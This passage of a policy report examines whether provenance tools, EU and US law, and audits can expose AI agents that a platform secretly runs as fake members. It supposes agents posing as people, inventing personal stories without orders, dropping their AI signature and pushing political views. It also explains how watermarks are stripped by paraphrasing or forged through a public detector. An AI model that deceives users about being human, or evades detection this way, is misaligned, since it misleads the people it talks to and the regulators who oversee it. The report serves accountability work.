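Instagram's label for AI personas comes closer to addressing who controls an account. TechRepublic's *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real* says the label is for accounts that present an AI-generated person as the identity behind the profile, and that creators who merely use AI tools don't need it. Instagram introduced an optional version in May 2026. MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label* reports that Instagram now stops recommending AI personas that lack the label.

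"Margaret H.", the invented gardener whose account agent 117 runs, would presumably need this label. But Instagram relies on account holders to declare their personas, so if Meta ran her account, Meta would have to report and penalise itself. Even with the label, readers would not know who ran the persona.

### Credentials attached to files

Content Credentials are signed notes that a camera, editing program or AI generator attaches to a file. They follow an open standard called C2PA, named after the industry coalition that oversees it. A note can record the camera model, the editing software or the AI system that produced the file, according to a *Washington Post* article copied in the AI Incident Database. Software can detect changes to a note, but anyone can remove the note by taking a screenshot or converting the file. If the platform ignores the note, readers may never see it.

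Indicator, a publication about digital deception, tested how often platforms label such files. In its first audit, in October 2025, it published 516 posts and found that five major platforms repeatedly failed to label AI content. For a second audit, in March 2026, it made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI.

| Platform | Share of AI content labelled, March 2026 |
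|---|---|
| LinkedIn and Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since October, but the results were still poor for an easy test. The test was easy because the files came from well-known generators whose makers had promised to mark them.

Some of the failures began with the tool that made the content. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, but Indicator found that the company did not seem to add Content Credentials to files from its own AI site. Meta AI instead uses a metadata field defined by the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. The IPTC notes that Instagram recognised some of these images as AI-generated, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

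Content Credentials are no help with the gutter story, because a plain text post has no file to carry them.

### Watermarks in the words

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words, so it survives copying and pasting. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe Google's version, SynthID-Text. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. For each token, a small version of the method works like this:

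1. The software combines the previous four tokens with a secret key to produce a random-looking number, called a seed.
2. It draws eight candidates for the next token from the model's usual probabilities.
3. The candidates compete in pairs over three rounds. In each round, the seed gives every candidate a score of 0 or 1, and the higher score wins, with ties broken at random.
4. The final winner becomes the next token.

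Only someone with the key can detect the pattern, by recomputing the scores. The scores average about 0.5 in ordinary text and more in watermarked text.

Watermarks are harder to detect in short posts, which contain fewer word choices. *VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler method in which a key is used to colour about half of the possible choices green, and the model favours those. Ordinary text is about half green by chance. To keep false alarms below one in 100,000, a detector must find at least 41 green choices out of 50, or 131 out of 200. If the watermark makes 70% of choices green, a 200-token text will usually be detected, with about 140 green choices, while a 50-token post will usually be missed, with about 35. In the paper's tests, the detector caught 93.6% of watermarked texts at 100 tokens and 99.4% at 200.

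Most watermark research uses texts of about 200 tokens, and *Look It Up* (2026) calls reliable marking of shorter texts, such as social media posts, an open challenge.

Paraphrasing is the other main weakness. When a second model reworded the watermarked texts in *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), detection fell to 35% for one model's texts and 57% for another's. Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, report that rewording removed nearly every watermark their detectors had found. They also report that the detectors missed 70% to 83% of watermarked texts before rewording. The second result is less convincing because they tested only 30 texts per method and used an open-source copy of SynthID. They cite a larger study in which SynthID detected 99.8% of unaltered texts but only about half after moderate paraphrasing.

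Even a clearly detected watermark doesn't show who controlled the account. Anthropic began watermarking its Claude models' text to comply with EU law. It explains in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) that the watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited, and carries no information about the user. A similar watermark on a platform would look the same in Margaret's story and in a post by a real gardener who used the platform's writing tool. A platform could use a watermark that also identifies the agent, like the one Nian and colleagues describe, but outsiders could not read it without the platform's help.

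Access to detectors is uneven. Anthropic offers a private preview of its text detector to eligible regulators, fact-checkers, independent researchers and others, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Meta's public checker accepts images, video and audio, according to a survey by the EBU (2026), the association of European public broadcasters. The survey also cites a Reuters finding that the checker missed some of Meta's own images after cropping. In Engadget's *Meta built an AI detection tool to ID images and video*, the reporter reached a daily limit after a handful of checks.

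In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 AI providers and found none for seven. Only one of the other six providers had a detector that recognised every test image from its own generator.

### Where an account is based

X's "About this account" panel, launched in November 2025, shows the country or region where an account is based. It soon produced useful leads, such as several accounts posing as Trump-supporting women that were apparently in Thailand (Axios, 2025). But location is weak evidence of who runs an account, and Fortune (2025) noted that nothing linked the newly exposed accounts to foreign governments.

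The panel also contained errors, such as listing the American author Hank Green as being in Japan. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, blamed an old database, VPNs and devices whose traffic had passed through another region, according to Social Media Today. Bier promised "nearly 99.99%" accuracy. Even at 99.99%, the panel would be wrong about 10,000 of every 100 million accounts.

When a platform runs an account itself, the accuracy of the account's location label matters less than who supplies the data. X's location panel might show where the company's servers are, but the company could also enter any country it liked. Users could not check the records behind the panel. They opened it more than 360 million times within days of its launch, according to Android Central's *X's new 'transparent' location labels for accounts have people questioning everything* (2025).

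### Who signs a post on Bluesky

On most social networks, the public has only the company's word that an account published a post. Bluesky adds a digital signature, which anyone can check with a public key but only someone with the matching private key can produce. Bluesky runs on the AT Protocol, a set of shared technical rules under which each account's posts, likes and follows sit in a public repository. The server that hosts the account signs the whole repository whenever it changes. According to a draft IETF standard, signing the repository as a whole, instead of each post separately, lets observers detect missing or withheld records.

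Each account has two kinds of key. The signing key approves changes to the repository, while a rotation key controls the account's identity and can replace the signing key. *Authenticated Transfer* (Newbold and Holmgren, 2025) confirms that the host holds the signing key. By default, the host also holds the only rotation key, according to Bluesky's account recovery guide. Users can add their own rotation key, but *Rotation Key Census, December 2025* (Rob, 2025) found only 157 who had, among about 4.09 million recently active accounts on Bluesky's servers, or roughly one in 26,000.

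Users who hold their own rotation key can move to another host without the old one's consent, but their current host can still forge posts because it has the signing key. It can post, like and follow as the user, and nobody could cryptographically distinguish this from the user's real activity (kevinak.se, 2026). The user could at least notice a forged post in the public repository.

A host that replaced a signing key would leave a trace in a public directory of keys, but a host that already holds the key doesn't need to replace it. Bluesky has operated that directory, and announced its support for an independent operator in *Creating an Independent Public Ledger of Credentials (PLC) Directory Organization* (2025). Its *AT Protocol Roadmap (Spring 2026)* (2026) reports progress on that plan and new software for running live copies of the directory, which should make the directory harder to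 rewrite.

Rob also counted 997 accounts that were alone on their server, so their owners probably controlled them. Those owners hold their own signing keys, so Bluesky can't sign posts for them. But in any system where users hold their own keys, a company can create an account for Margaret, generate her keys and sign her stories. Every signature would be valid, because a signature only proves that someone with Margaret's key signed the post.

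### Margaret's post under every tool

Suppose a platform offers all of these tools and Margaret, without a label, posts a 50-token gutter story that the platform's own model wrote.

| Tool | What a member sees | What an outside investigator can learn | What the company knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account label | None | Nothing | That it left the account unlabelled |
| Content Credentials | None | Nothing, because there is no file | Nothing more |
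| Text watermark | Nothing | With access to the detector, perhaps that the platform's model was involved | The key, and which of its models it marks |
| Origin panel | A country | The same country | Whether the country is true |
| Signature | Nothing unusual | That the account's key signed the post | Which software asked for the signature |

A member learns almost nothing about who runs the account. If Margaret added a picture from the platform's image generator, a member might identify it as AI-generated with a public checker, but real gardeners post AI-generated pictures too.

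An investigator with access to the text detector could get a stronger result by combining an account's posts. Margaret writes 40 posts a week, or about 2,000 tokens. If the watermark makes 60% of choices green, a single post has about 30 green choices out of 50, well short of the 41 required. A week of posts has about 1,200 out of 2,000, which is above the threshold of about 1,100 for a text of that length. The investigator could then conclude that the platform's model was involved in much of what Margaret posts. Members who write everything with the platform's tool would give the same result, so the test would only identify accounts to examine. It also works only if the company leaves the watermark on for its own agents.

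### Making the platform's word checkable

The platform chooses which accounts to label, holds the watermark key, supplies the country information and, on Bluesky, usually signs the posts. A provenance mark that the platform controls is therefore the platform's own statement about where a post came from, but readers may trust it more than an ordinary company statement. *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries* (Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, 2026) found that provenance details on news images made readers trust both the images and the source more.

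Watermarks are the easiest of these statements to make checkable. In the system Luan and colleagues propose, the provider first publishes a signed record that commits it to a key, a detection rule and a description of the outputs it will mark. An auditor later sends disguised pieces of a text to the detection service. The service returns results with a proof that it used the promised key, and the auditor calculates the verdict. The provider could refuse to answer, but it could not pass off a false result. An auditor would still have to sample the provider's outputs, including those of its internal agents, to find out whether it marks everything it promised to.

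If a watermark detector is public, outsiders can use it to forge watermarked text. Suppose a forger's own model generates two candidates for each token, and the forger uses the detector to check their colours and picks a green one whenever possible. Out of 200 tokens, about 150 (75%) will be green, well above the threshold of 131. This takes about 300 queries. A rival could frame the platform this way, and a guilty platform could claim that a rival had done so. A detected watermark is therefore a reason to examine the company's records, but it can't replace them.

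Account labels need to come with a promise that the company runs none of the unlabelled accounts. It could sign a complete list of the accounts it runs, declare that there are no others, and record each version in a tamper-evident log. A single unlisted platform-run account would then disprove the declaration. An outside auditor could check the list against the company's account-creation records and countersign it, but would still need a detector to find platform-run accounts opened through the ordinary sign-up page.

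## What does the law require of a platform's own automated accounts?

Most internet law treats a platform as the host of other people's posts. A platform that writes posts itself loses a host's special protection for them and must obey the same consumer and disclosure laws as any other company. In the EU, these laws would probably apply to an unlabelled AI account that poses as an ordinary member and talks to people. US law has more gaps, especially for political accounts. No regulator has publicly applied any of these laws to hidden AI accounts on a large social network.

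Two hypothetical accounts show where the laws differ. The platform's software runs both, and neither is labelled as automated. Margaret H., the gardener with the leaking gutter, posts stories that keep a group active but don't sell anything. Tom says he restores motorcycles, and he writes that a bill to fine social networks for harming children would shut down his club's group.

### Author and host

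Article 6 of the DSA protects a platform from liability for illegal material that a user stores on it, as long as the platform doesn't know about the material or removes it quickly after finding out. The protection doesn't apply if the user is "acting under the authority or the control of the provider", as Margaret is. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from claims over information provided by someone else, but Margaret's stories come from the platform itself.

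A post can lose this protection and still be lawful. A story about a gutter, for example, is legal whoever writes it, so a regulator can act only if the deception breaks a law.

### What the DSA makes very large platforms assess

Article 34 of the DSA requires very large online platforms to assess systemic risks from the "design or functioning" of their service and its related systems, including algorithmic systems, and from how people use the service. They must do this every year and before launching any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, children and people's well-being.

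The same article requires platforms to consider "intentional manipulation of their service", including inauthentic use and automated exploitation. That wording suggests an attack by an outsider. A company would still gain little by arguing that it can't manipulate its own service, because its posting agents are plainly part of how the service functions.

A bigger limitation is that Article 34 requires an assessment but doesn't ban anything. The company also initially judges what is serious enough to include. It could decide that 200 agents among tens of millions of members have no critical impact and launch them without a special assessment.

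Article 35 requires a platform to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it has identified. These can include changing the design of the service or improving internal testing, documentation and supervision. For Margaret, the obvious measures are to label the account or switch it off. Article 42 requires the platform to send its risk assessment and a description of its measures to the European Commission and its national Digital Services Coordinator. It must later publish both, though it may remove confidential information from the public version. The platform must keep the supporting documents for each assessment for at least three years, but these articles don't specifically require a log of its agents' actions.

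The DSA's public record of moderation decisions wouldn't reveal Margaret either. Under Article 17, a platform that removes a user's post or suspends an account for breaking the law or the platform's rules must normally give the user a statement of reasons. Article 24 requires online platforms to send those statements to a public database. If the platform leaves Margaret alone, it has no statement to send. Even if it deleted the account, it could argue that no statement was required because the account was its own.

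### The Grok investigation

The Commission is already testing how these duties apply to a platform's own AI. On 26 January 2026 it opened a formal investigation into X's use of Grok (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Users had asked the chatbot to alter photographs of real people, and it had produced sexualised images, including images of children. The investigation concerns illegal images and the assessment of risks, and the Commission has not accused X of running covert or coordinated accounts.

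The Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service, and whether it should have completed a special risk report and sent it to the Commission before launching the functions. According to PPC Land, the alleged failures would breach Articles 34(1), 34(2), 35(1) and 42(2). The reference to Article 42(2) is puzzling, because it deals with information about moderation staff, while the duty to send in risk reports is in Article 42(4).

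Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that X had published three annual risk reports without assessing Grok. One of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. After examining the legal and technical links between X and Grok and distinguishing three variants of the chatbot, Vergnolle concludes that X should have included Grok in the reports because it is either part of X's service or a related system.

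That question matters for hidden accounts too. If a platform could leave an AI tool out of its assessment because another company in the same group develops it, it could move its gardening agents into a subsidiary and leave them out. If the Commission establishes that platforms must include such tools, failing to assess them could itself be an infringement. A regulator that found an unreported network might then have a case without proving why the company built it.

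Grok is still an imperfect test because people typed the requests that produced the images, so X can say that its users shared responsibility for them. Nobody outside the company asked for Margaret's stories. But the Commission could open a case about Grok because Grok was publicly known.

The case was still undecided on 3 December 2026, when Vergnolle wrote about it. The Commission can demand information, carry out inspections, impose temporary measures, accept commitments from X or fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* reports 20 preliminary findings of a breach under the DSA but fines against only three companies, including X in a separate case.

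### Posing as a customer

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under the FTC's 1983 policy, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their decisions about a product. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. The agency used this law against Ashley Madison and NGL, so the law covers a service that writes fake messages to its own users.

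Margaret would easily mislead a reasonable member, but the FTC would find it harder to show that the deception was material. Ashley Madison's customers paid to answer fake women, while members can answer Margaret for free. The FTC could argue that people spend time in the group, and hand over data, because they believe their neighbours are there. It would have a simpler case if the company had publicly promised to remove fake accounts, because running some itself would make that promise a false claim about its own product.

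Even then, the penalty might be small. Since the Supreme Court's 2021 ruling in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, the FTC can't use its usual route to federal court to recover customers' money. It also generally can't fine a company for a first breach of Section 5 alone, but it can seek fines when a company knowingly breaks one of its specific rules. A 2024 rule bans businesses from creating testimonials by people who don't exist, so the platform would take a much greater risk if an automated account posing as a person recommended a product.

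EU law fits Margaret's case better. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists practices that are always unfair, and point 22 bans a trader from "falsely representing oneself as a consumer". Because the practice is on the list, a regulator doesn't have to show that it changed anyone's decision. It also doesn't matter whether a manager ordered the persona or the agents created it without being told to.

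The directive covers only practices directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers. A gutter story makes the group more attractive, and the group is part of the product, though the platform would presumably argue that the story promotes nothing. Free membership probably wouldn't exempt the platform either. In 2018 Italy's competition authority fined Facebook under the Italian version of these rules for presenting its service as free without making clear that it profited from users' data.

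### When software has to identify itself

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design those systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list bots on social networks among the systems covered, and treat a company that builds a chatbot for its own use as a provider. Article 50 does not make a platform responsible for labelling other people's AI content that it merely carries.

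Under the guidelines, an agent should also disclose on whose behalf it is acting, because the word "AI" doesn't tell readers who runs an account. Margaret, for example, should disclose that she is artificial and acts for the platform. A notice in the terms of service is not enough, nor is a watermark that people can't see or a vague word such as "assistant". The disclosure also has to continue throughout the system's life. If the gardening agents gradually dropped their "AI helper" signature, the company would probably be in breach even if nobody had planned the change.

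Margaret probably wouldn't be exempt from the Act as an experiment. The Act exempts testing before a system goes into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. It separately exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research. A company that planted AI accounts that chat with users on its live service to test its own detectors would have to show that the research exemption applied or label the accounts, which would spoil the test.

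The rule still leaves several ways out:

- The Act defines a provider as someone who puts a system into service "under their own name or trademark". A company that hides its name could argue that it doesn't meet the definition, although a court would probably be reluctant to reward it for hiding.
- An interaction has to go both ways. Margaret qualifies by answering members, but an agent that only presses "like" probably doesn't.
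- Simple scripts are not AI systems. Sendit's list of about 175 stock messages would probably fall outside the rule, and so would Ashley Madison's "anybody home? lol".
- If a contractor builds and runs the agents, the contractor may be the provider. The platform has separate duties as a "deployer" if it controls how the AI is used, but a client that leaves such choices to an agency may have none. The guidelines give the example of an advertising agency, and a platform could similarly buy "community activity" and not ask how it was made.

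Article 50 also requires providers to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Seyfarth's *European Commission Press Release* (2026) explains that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. Deployers must visibly label deepfakes. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a deepfake can show a person who could plausibly exist, so a realistic AI portrait of Margaret may need a label even though she does not exist.

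The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules for AI built into very large platforms, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The office also has a confidential reporting tool for people who work with AI providers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Former employees and internal messages were important in the earlier cases, so this tool may do more to expose a hidden network than the labelling rule.

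California's bot law is older and narrower. As passed in 2018, it forbids using a bot to mislead people in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about a message's content and so encourage a purchase or influence a vote in an election. The law defines a bot as an account whose posts or actions are all, or nearly all, automated. Disclosing that the account is a bot is a complete defence.

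Lawmakers removed a proposed duty for platforms to act on reports of bots, and the final law places no duty on "service providers of online platforms". That phrase seems to describe companies such as web hosts. It probably wouldn't exempt a social network that ran its own bots, because the ban applies to any "person", including a corporation. But the law probably doesn't apply to Margaret, because Margaret isn't selling anything. The law also requires intent, which would be hard to prove if the agents started deceiving people without being told to.

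AB 410, a bill introduced in 2025, proposed to remove most of these limits by making bots identify themselves at first contact and answer truthfully when asked. Since January 2026, another California law, SB 243, has required operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. If Margaret formed lasting friendships with members, a court might count the account as a companion chatbot, though lawmakers wrote the law for services that people knowingly sign up for.

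### The same laws and a political account

Tom's posts about the bill fall outside most consumer law because he isn't promoting a product. The FTC might still argue that the platform falsely promised to remove fake accounts, since that claim is about the platform and not the bill. California's bot law doesn't cover Tom either, because a bill in a legislature isn't "a vote in an election". It would apply only if Tom began urging people to vote against the politician who sponsored the bill. A broader US law would face First Amendment problems, since the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that a statement doesn't lose constitutional protection merely because it is false.

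| Law | Margaret, who keeps a group busy | Tom, who opposes a bill | Does intent to deceive matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | The company must assess and reduce any systemic risk to consumers' rights | The same, for risks to public debate and elections | No |
| EU consumer law | Probably bans the account | Probably doesn't apply | No |
| US consumer law | Applies if the deception affects people's choices about the service | Applies only through false claims about the platform | No |
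| AI Act, Article 50(1) | Requires disclosure because Margaret answers members | Requires disclosure if Tom answers members | No |
| California's bot law | Applies only if Margaret encourages a purchase | Applies only if Tom tries to influence an election | Yes |

Tom faces more obstacles in the EU. Article 34 of the DSA requires platforms to assess risks to civic discourse and elections. The Commission opened a case against TikTok after bots promoted a candidate on the platform in Romania's 2024 presidential election. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that the Commission wanted to be sure no technology executive had intervened in an election to suit their own preferences, as Dumitrescu reports in *TikTok risks fine worth 6% of global turnover*. The case concerns TikTok's alleged failure to limit interference, but Regnier's remark would apply directly to a platform that ran Tom.

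The AI Act also requires deployers to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public about matters such as politics. A company could claim that Tom's posts are only opinion. It could also use the exemption for text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. The review must cover the substance of the text, not just the spelling, but at two minutes per post, seven full-time reviewers could still approve about 8,000 posts a week. If Tom replied to people directly, the separate duty to tell them they are talking to AI would still apply. That duty might not apply if staff properly reviewed each reply and sent it themselves.

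The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, may close part of this gap. It covers messages designed to influence an election or a legislative process, including those an organisation produces in-house. It requires these messages to carry a label naming the sponsor. Tom's posts seem to fit that description, but the regulation excludes political opinions people express in a personal capacity. The platform would benefit from that exclusion as long as everyone believed Tom was a person.

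These disclosure laws mostly apply to one account or message at a time, so 200 properly labelled agents could all follow a single instruction to praise the same politician without breaking them. Article 34 is broad enough to cover the agents' combined effect, but the platform itself would make the first assessment.

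## Can a platform be trusted to audit itself?

A platform's staff are most likely to notice when its automated accounts start deceiving members without orders, and a company that wants to stop this can probably rely on those staff. Their findings are much less reassuring if the company ordered the accounts or profits from them. Evidence from Facebook suggests that staff find abuse but managers decide how much to do about it. EU law therefore makes very large platforms pay for an outside audit every year. Most auditors of X, Meta and TikTok have so far given no opinion on the duties that would cover a platform's own hidden accounts. An experiment with polluting factories in India suggests that auditors become far more honest when the company they audit neither chooses nor pays them.

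### The conflict of interest

Suppose the company behind the 200 invented gardening agents decides to check whether its automated accounts deceive anyone. It chooses which systems to check, holds the prompts, logs and account-creation records, and pays the checkers, whether they are employees or an outside firm. If they find the agents, the company loses the extra posts the agents bring in and may have to pay a fine. An honest company is in the same position, so outsiders can't tell its clean result from a dishonest company's.

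The power to choose an assessment's scope is the easiest of these to overlook, because an assessment can be accurate about everything it covers and still omit the platform's own agents. Under Article 34 of the DSA, platforms must consider their recommender systems "and any other relevant algorithmic system". In the summary of its third risk assessment, X (2025) lists its recommender systems, moderation, terms, advertising systems and data practices, and leaves out the broader phrase, which would cover software that posts. That may only be shorthand, but X's reports also left out Grok, and Vergnolle doubts that self-assessments can work if platforms decide arbitrarily which services to include.

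### What insiders can do

The best argument for internal audits is access. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), most of whom worked at Google, point out in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* that outside auditors can often see only a finished system's outputs, because companies protect their models and training data as trade secrets. Employees can examine a system before launch and trace a fault to the team that can fix it.

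A platform's own staff can investigate much faster than outsiders. An employee can list the company's unlabelled accounts in seconds, read their prompts and have them switched off the same afternoon. Meta's Oversight Board, as an outsider, waited almost five months for a list without names.

Raji and colleagues divide an internal audit into five stages. For the gardening agents, it could work like this:

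1. **Scoping.** The auditors establish what the system is for and whom it could harm. They list all the software that can post, including any that contractors run, and ask how each system could mislead a member.
2. **Mapping.** They interview the people who built the agents and record who is responsible for what. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety-engineering method that lists the ways a system could fail and the consequences. One entry might be "an agent told to raise posting invents a personal story".
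3. **Artifact collection.** They gather the standing instructions, action logs and entries in the exemption register. If a document is missing, they report that too.
4. **Testing.** They try to provoke the failures on their list. For example, they could run copies of the agents in closed groups where simulated members reply more often to personal stories than to discussion questions.
5. **Reflection.** They rate each risk by its likelihood and severity, agree on remedies with the engineers and write a report. They may recommend cancelling the project.

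The auditors keep the documents in a "design history file", an idea Raji and colleagues borrow from medical device makers. If the auditors warned about invented personas in March and a manager launched the agents anyway, an investigator could later find both the warning and the decision.

This framework is designed for audits before launch, but the invented neighbours took a month to appear. The auditors would need to repeat their tests on the live agents, especially after a change to the model, the prompt or the shared memory. Raji and colleagues also leave open how a company decides which systems to audit. If product managers decide, the gardening agents may never reach the first stage, so it would be safer to audit all software that can post.

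The paper acknowledges that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they examine, and warns that an audit can become a way to manage the company's reputation. It treats internal audits as one part of a wider system of checks.

Article 41 of the DSA is meant to protect such work from pressure. It requires a very large platform to have a compliance function independent of its operational functions. The head of compliance reports directly to the company's management body and cannot be removed without its approval. Compliance officers must ensure that the company identifies and properly reports the risks in Article 34, and they organise and supervise the yearly outside audit.

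If the internal auditors reported to the head of compliance, the manager of the gardening agents could not suppress their findings. But Article 41 makes compliance officers independent only of the product teams, and they are still part of the company. They can warn the management body about the agents but can't overrule it.

### Sophie Zhang's findings at Facebook

Sophie Zhang was a data scientist on the Facebook team that dealt with fake engagement. The company fired her in 2020 after nearly three years, according to Ortutay's *Facebook whistleblower* (2021). On her last day she posted a 7,800-word memo to the company's internal forum, describing evidence that governments in countries such as Honduras and Azerbaijan were using fake accounts to influence their own citizens. In the memo, which The Guardian's *How Facebook let fake engagement distort global politics* (2021) quotes, she wrote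 that Facebook's official reason for firing her was poor performance.

The Honduran network used fake Pages to make President Juan Orlando Hernández look popular. Zhang expected Facebook to investigate once she had told the right people, but one manager replied, "I don’t think Honduras is big on people’s minds here", according to the Whistleblowers Blog. Facebook took nearly a year to remove the Honduran network and 14 months to remove the one in Azerbaijan, The Verge Today reports. At 8,000 posts a week, the gardening agents would publish almost half a million more posts during a 14-month delay.

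In 2019, Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice-president of integrity, told Zhang that the company faced hundreds or thousands of types of abuse and should begin with the most important countries and problems. His explanation is reasonable for a team with more cases than investigators. Facebook publicly disputed Zhang's account of its priorities and said it had removed more than 100 networks. Zhang wrote that she had made decisions with great political influence in her spare time, "with no oversight whatsoever" (quoted in Willison, 2020).

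The same explanation would be much weaker for accounts that the company ran itself, because staff could look up the operator and stop the agents with a single command. But a team that ranks cases by size might still put 200 agents in gardening groups near the bottom.

Zhang's case also shows the limits of a better reporting line. Her complaint reached a vice-president, so the senior people responsible for integrity knew about the problem, but they disagreed with her about how urgent it was.

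### Meta's limit on lost revenue

Facebook had little to gain financially from the Honduran network. Scam advertisements are a closer analogy to a platform's own agents because Meta earned money from the ads, although outsiders placed them. In 2025, Reuters described internal Meta documents showing how the company weighed enforcement against revenue.

According to Fortune, Meta banned advertisers for fraud only when it was at least 95% certain. It charged higher prices to some suspected scammers who fell below that threshold. When enforcement staff proposed closing fraudulent accounts, Meta sought assurance that its growth teams would not object "given the revenue impact".

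PYMNTS reports that, in the first half of 2025, Meta's advertising integrity teams had instructions not to take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of projected revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. Meta estimated that it earned about $3.5 billion every six months from ads that carried a higher legal risk, so the limit equalled roughly 4% of the revenue from those ads. Even a team that was excellent at finding scams could have had to leave most of them running.

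Meta rejects this account. Its spokesman Andy Stone said that the documents "present a selective view" and that an internal estimate of revenue from scams and other banned ads was too broad, according to Reuters reporters Horwitz and Tham. Meta described the 0.15% figure as a forecast, not a strict cap, according to a summary by Himpfen. *Bombshell report exposes how Meta relied on scam ad profits* quotes Stone as saying that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising so far in 2025. Meta defended the higher prices by saying that they made suspicious advertisers less competitive. In its tests, scam reports fell and total advertising revenue fell slightly, according to PPC Land.

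Staff learn what managers expect even from a forecast of acceptable losses. If the gardening agents raised posting by a third, a similar forecast of acceptable losses in posts could discourage a team from switching them off, even if nobody ordered a cover-up. However, leaked documents can give a one-sided account, and Meta's removals were substantial.

An internal audit team may need independence from the chief executive as well as from product managers. Reuters reports that in the second half of 2024, a Meta team cut scams and other banned ads from 19% to 9% of the company's advertising revenue from China. According to a document from late that year, the team was "asked to pause" after input from chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, and Meta later disbanded it. Reuters could not establish exactly what Zuckerberg had said, so this doesn't prove that he ordered the team to stop.

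Auditors need to keep the company from preparing for their checks. When Meta feared that Japan would make it verify all advertisers, it launched an enforcement drive and worked to make scam ads "not findable", according to Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026). If a company knows where a regulator will look, a clean result there is weak evidence about the rest of the service, even though removing the scams helps users.

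### What the outside audits concluded

Article 37 of the DSA requires a very large platform to undergo an independent audit at least once a year, at its own expense. The platform chooses the auditor. It must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises and must not try to influence the result. If the auditor recommends changes, the platform has to make them or explain why it won't.

X kept considerable control over its 2025 audit, even though an outside firm conducted it. According to BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), X hired the accounting firm and was responsible for selecting and interpreting the requirements and developing benchmarks. BDO formed its own opinion, but it measured X largely against standards that X had helped to set.

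*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviews all 19 audits from the first round, in 2024. Three large firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of them. Auditors mostly checked whether platforms had the right procedures and paperwork. Only FTI Consulting, X's previous auditor, gave negative conclusions on the systemic risk duties in Articles 34 and 35. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender systems, moderation, advertising and use of data affected those risks. X said it had a separate assessment of data risks but couldn't produce it.

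X refused to implement FTI's recommendations on these articles, arguing that the European Commission was still investigating and might reach a different view. It then hired BDO, which belongs to an industry group that advises auditors, in many cases, to give no conclusion on a duty the Commission is investigating. The group's stated reason is that the Commission may hold evidence the auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

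BDO's report covers 75 requirements:

| What BDO did | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Gave a positive conclusion, with or without comments | 51 |
| Checked only the design of the process, because no relevant case had occurred | 14 |
| Gave no conclusion, because the Commission was investigating | 10 |

BDO's overall opinion was "Negative", but it said the opinion would have been "Positive with comments" if not for the ten untested requirements. These included the main duties to assess and reduce risks. The audit period ran to 30 June 2025 and included Grok's "white genocide" replies in May, but BDO reached no conclusion on whether X had properly assessed its risks, whether from Grok or anything else.

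In the first round of audits, EY audited Meta's Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok, according to *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026). Albert reports that the auditors gave no opinion on Articles 34 and 35 for any of the three services because of Commission investigations. Both companies kept their auditors for the 2025 round.

KPMG (2026) found that positive audit conclusions across all platforms rose from 72% to 79% in 2025, while negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. These shares and the share that was positive with comments add up to 100% in both years, so the figures evidently leave out duties on which auditors gave no conclusion. KPMG, which has an interest as a DSA auditor, acknowledges that the Commission's investigations still constrained the overall results. *From First to Second Iteration*, by the European civil-society groups Liberties and EPD, found no substantive development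 in how platforms assessed risks to elections and public debate.

Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that the third round was still incomplete on 1 December 2026. They also report that FTI found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, so not every platform replaces a critical auditor. But long investigations can keep auditors silent for years. The Commission opened its case on Facebook and Instagram in April 2024, and the parts on deceptive ads and disinformation were still open in late November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*.

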